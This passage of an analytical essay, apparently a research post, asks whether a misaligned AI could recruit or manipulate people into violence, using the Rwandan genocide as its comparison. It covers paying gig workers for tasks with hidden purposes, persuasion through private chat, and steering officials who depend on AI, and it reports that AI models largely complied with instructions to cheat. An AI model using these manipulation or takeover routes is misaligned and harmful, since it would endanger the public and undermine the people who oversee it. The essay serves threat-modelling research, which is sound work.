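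An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers copied Stanley Milgram's studies of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them* reports that obedience was around 90 per cent whether a robot or a human gave the orders. But each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the two.

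Obedience in Milgram's experiments varied greatly with the circumstances. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, 43.6 per cent of whom went on to the maximum shock. Obedience depended on, among other things, how legitimate and how directive the experimenter was, how far away he was, and whether other people were pressing the participant to disobey. Distance would weaken the authority of an AI on a telephone, since nobody would be in the room with the user, who could simply stop replying.

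In all the laboratory experiments, human researchers had put the machine in charge. A participant who obeyed the robot may have been deferring to the university that installed it, just as Rwandans obeyed a conseiller partly because the state had appointed him. A misaligned AI acting alone would have no such backing unless an institution had already given it authority or people did not realize that the orders came from it.

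### Paying people to carry out tasks

Software already assembles and supervises workers without much personal authority. Delivery and ride-hailing apps assign jobs, track workers' locations and can cut off those who perform badly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions ride-hailing algorithms, set to maximize profit, that urged drivers to move in order to raise fares artificially. The drivers moved because they earned their money through the app.

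In 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hire people for jobs in the physical world. It launched on 1 February, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly listed on 20 February. About a third came through channels meant for software, though a person could have been behind many of them. The median pay was $25. The site's records labelled nearly every employer as human, including those that used the software channels, so workers could not reliably tell who or what was hiring them.

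Very little of this work seems to have been done. Employers had marked 12 per cent of the tasks as completed, and nearly all of those had no recorded worker. By Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown, employers had filled about 295 of the 12,049 places, or 2.4 per cent, despite more than 50,000 applications. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Plenty of people were willing to work, but evidently too few employers followed through.

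Those figures come from the site's first weeks and are probably a poor guide to what AI agents can do now. In its profile with the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company describes live trials meant to show how agents hire, pay and coordinate people, including a laundromat run by an AI. An agent that can run a laundromat has some of a conseiller's practical skills, such as drawing up a rota and noticing who is absent.

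However, an AI can use those skills only on people who have agreed to work for it. A conseiller could call on every man in the sector, including those who wanted nothing to do with him. A hiring platform can at worst withhold pay or refuse further work, which does not threaten someone who never signed up.

An AI that paid people online could in principle get help from workers who would refuse if they understood what they were contributing to, because they see only a description of the task and may not know its purpose. Rwanda's organizers did not have this advantage, since everyone at a roadblock knew what it was for. Hiding the purpose works only for tasks that look harmless on their own, so it could not get someone to attack a neighbour unknowingly. A payment of $25 for an errand also gives little idea of how much people would demand to commit a serious crime.

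A platform can also screen tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with one false alarm. The site was not using such rules at the time. Payment also leaves records with banks and platforms, and workers lose that incentive when the money runs out.

### Punishment and impunity

The two functions that depended on force would be the hardest for an AI to perform alone. It might be able to harm people through their money or private information, but in most countries its victims could go to the police. A Rwandan whom the conseiller threatened had no authority to turn to, because the conseiller's superiors also wanted him to take part.

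An AI that doesn't control the police or courts can promise people that they won't be punished, but it can't keep that promise. People would soon find out. The English rioters, for example, could see within days that the police were making arrests. RTLM's assurances of impunity were believable because Rwandans could see that nobody was punishing the killers at the time.

An AI would be in a much stronger position under a government that already wanted the violence, because the government would supply the force and impunity. But the AI would then be working with an administration.

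### Can private conversation replace the neighbour's visit?

An AI might try to build a following of people who would act because they trusted it or believed in its cause, instead of paying them. Its main tool would be conversation, so its success would depend largely on whether conversation could replace the visit from a neighbour or an official.

An AI could plausibly do this work. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a widely used AI would already be in contact with many people. It could answer each person's doubts, come back the next day and concentrate on those who already sympathized. Suri and colleagues' finding about closeness suggests that people who felt attached to a chatbot might take its rules more seriously, but the researchers did not create the closeness themselves, so they cannot be sure it was the cause.

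Personal acquaintance was not always necessary in Rwanda either. The leader of the killers in Tare seems to have relied more on his reputation than on personal ties. An AI could also build a reputation, for instance by giving good advice over a long period.

An AI also would not have to recruit everyone itself, because its first followers might recruit others in person. Hardliners did this according to the two-step reading of RTLM's effects, but the evidence for that reading is weak. The AI would also still depend on local recruiters, whom it was supposed to replace.

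The case against starts from the fact that people talk to a chatbot in private. A man who answered the drum in Bwakira could see who else had come, and they could see him. This created what philosophers and economists call common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters because an attack is much less risky for each man if he can count on the rest. A chatbot could tell a man that thousands of others had agreed to join, but he would have little way of checking until he arrived at the meeting place.

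A private conversation also lacks the pressure of a crowd. Fujii's interviewee Olivier helped a boy escape when no other killers were present. An AI on his phone might have urged him to kill the boy, but it could not have watched him in person as other killers could.

Online groups could make up for some of this, because their members can see each other agreeing, as in the Facebook group that advertised the Tamworth protest. But a public invitation to an attack also reaches the police and people who want to stop it.

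Keeping everything private would not prevent discovery for long. Even if only one person in a thousand reported being approached, an AI that approached 100,000 people would be reported about 100 times, often with a written record of the conversation. Rwanda's organizers did not have to worry about informers, because the authorities an informer would have gone to were themselves involved.

Private conversation therefore looks like a poor substitute for an in-person visit when an act is dangerous and depends on other people turning up. It works much better for things people can do alone and at little risk, such as signing petitions, donating or voting. An AI could do considerable damage through such acts without assembling a crowd.

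### Officials who already rely on AI

An AI would not need to perform any of the six functions itself if it could act through people who already performed them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power and identifies three dangers: leaders could replace the people who work for them with AI systems loyal only to those leaders, someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that others use, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. According to a summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of companies that build the most advanced AI.

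*AI-enabled coups* is mainly about people misusing AI, but the same arrangements could help an AI with aims of its own. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, one participant argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. On this argument, the attempt would also make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

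The dismissal of Butare's prefect shows how quickly a change at the top of the hierarchy can spread. Whoever controlled the top did not have to win over the residents of each commune separately.

Officials who depended on an AI for information about events could be as open to its influence as Butare's officials were to the influence of radio after they lost their telephone lines, even if the AI never gave them an order. They would be safer if they could still call a colleague to check what it told them.

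People can be quick to accept a machine's judgment when they are unsure of their own. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played drone operators who had to decide whether a target contained enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision about whether to fire in 62 per cent of cases, and their accuracy in identifying targets fell from 72 to 54 per cent.

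The participants were not soldiers, nobody was at risk, and the pictures flashed by so quickly that most of them were unsure what they had seen. Those who were more confident were less likely to give way. Rwandan officials had fewer doubts of this kind, since a burgomaster usually knew who was Tutsi. The experiment is more relevant to questions that officials could not answer from local knowledge, such as whether a stranger's car was carrying rebels.

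AI could also make officials feel less responsible for what they order. Köbis and colleagues asked people to report the results of die rolls, with more pay for higher numbers. When people reported the results themselves, 95 per cent were honest, but only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy when they instructed a machine to report for them by setting a dial between accuracy and profit. The vague instruction apparently let them profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat. Rwandan orders to seek out the "enemy" were similarly vague, but people in the experiment stood to gain only a few cents by cheating.

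The same researchers compared how human and machine agents responded to plain instructions to cheat. About half the humans refused, even though they would have earned more by complying, while the machines nearly always complied. Explicitly prohibiting cheating made the machines comply less often but usually did not stop them entirely. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

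Refusal by subordinates was one of the few things that slowed the genocide. The government had to threaten, replace or kill reluctant officials before it could rely on their communes. Leaders would not face this obstacle if obedient AI systems did the officials' work. But if the systems reliably refused unlawful orders, the administration might be harder to turn against its own population than Rwanda's was, provided that nobody at the top could switch the safeguards off.

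Of the three ways an AI might get people to act for it, working through existing officials has the most support in the Rwandan evidence. It also requires the most to be in place beforehand, because the officials must already depend on the AI so heavily that they don't notice the manipulation and have no one else to ask.

### An AI might not need many people

The organizers of the Rwandan genocide needed so many civilians because they wanted to quickly wipe out a minority scattered across the whole country. An AI with different aims might need only a few people with access to a particular building or computer system, or some hired help with physical tasks.

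The summary of the coup report makes the broader point that even dictators have always depended on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. If such systems could also do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader or an AI would no longer need those people to cooperate, and it would no longer matter much whether they could be persuaded.

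Such an AI would still need most people not to interfere. Rwanda is a discouraging precedent, because the genocide went ahead even though most Hutu men did not join the violence. Many stayed at home out of fear or because they saw no way to stop it. Experiments that count how many people a chatbot can move to act would miss this passivity, because a population that did nothing would look the same as one that the AI had failed to persuade.
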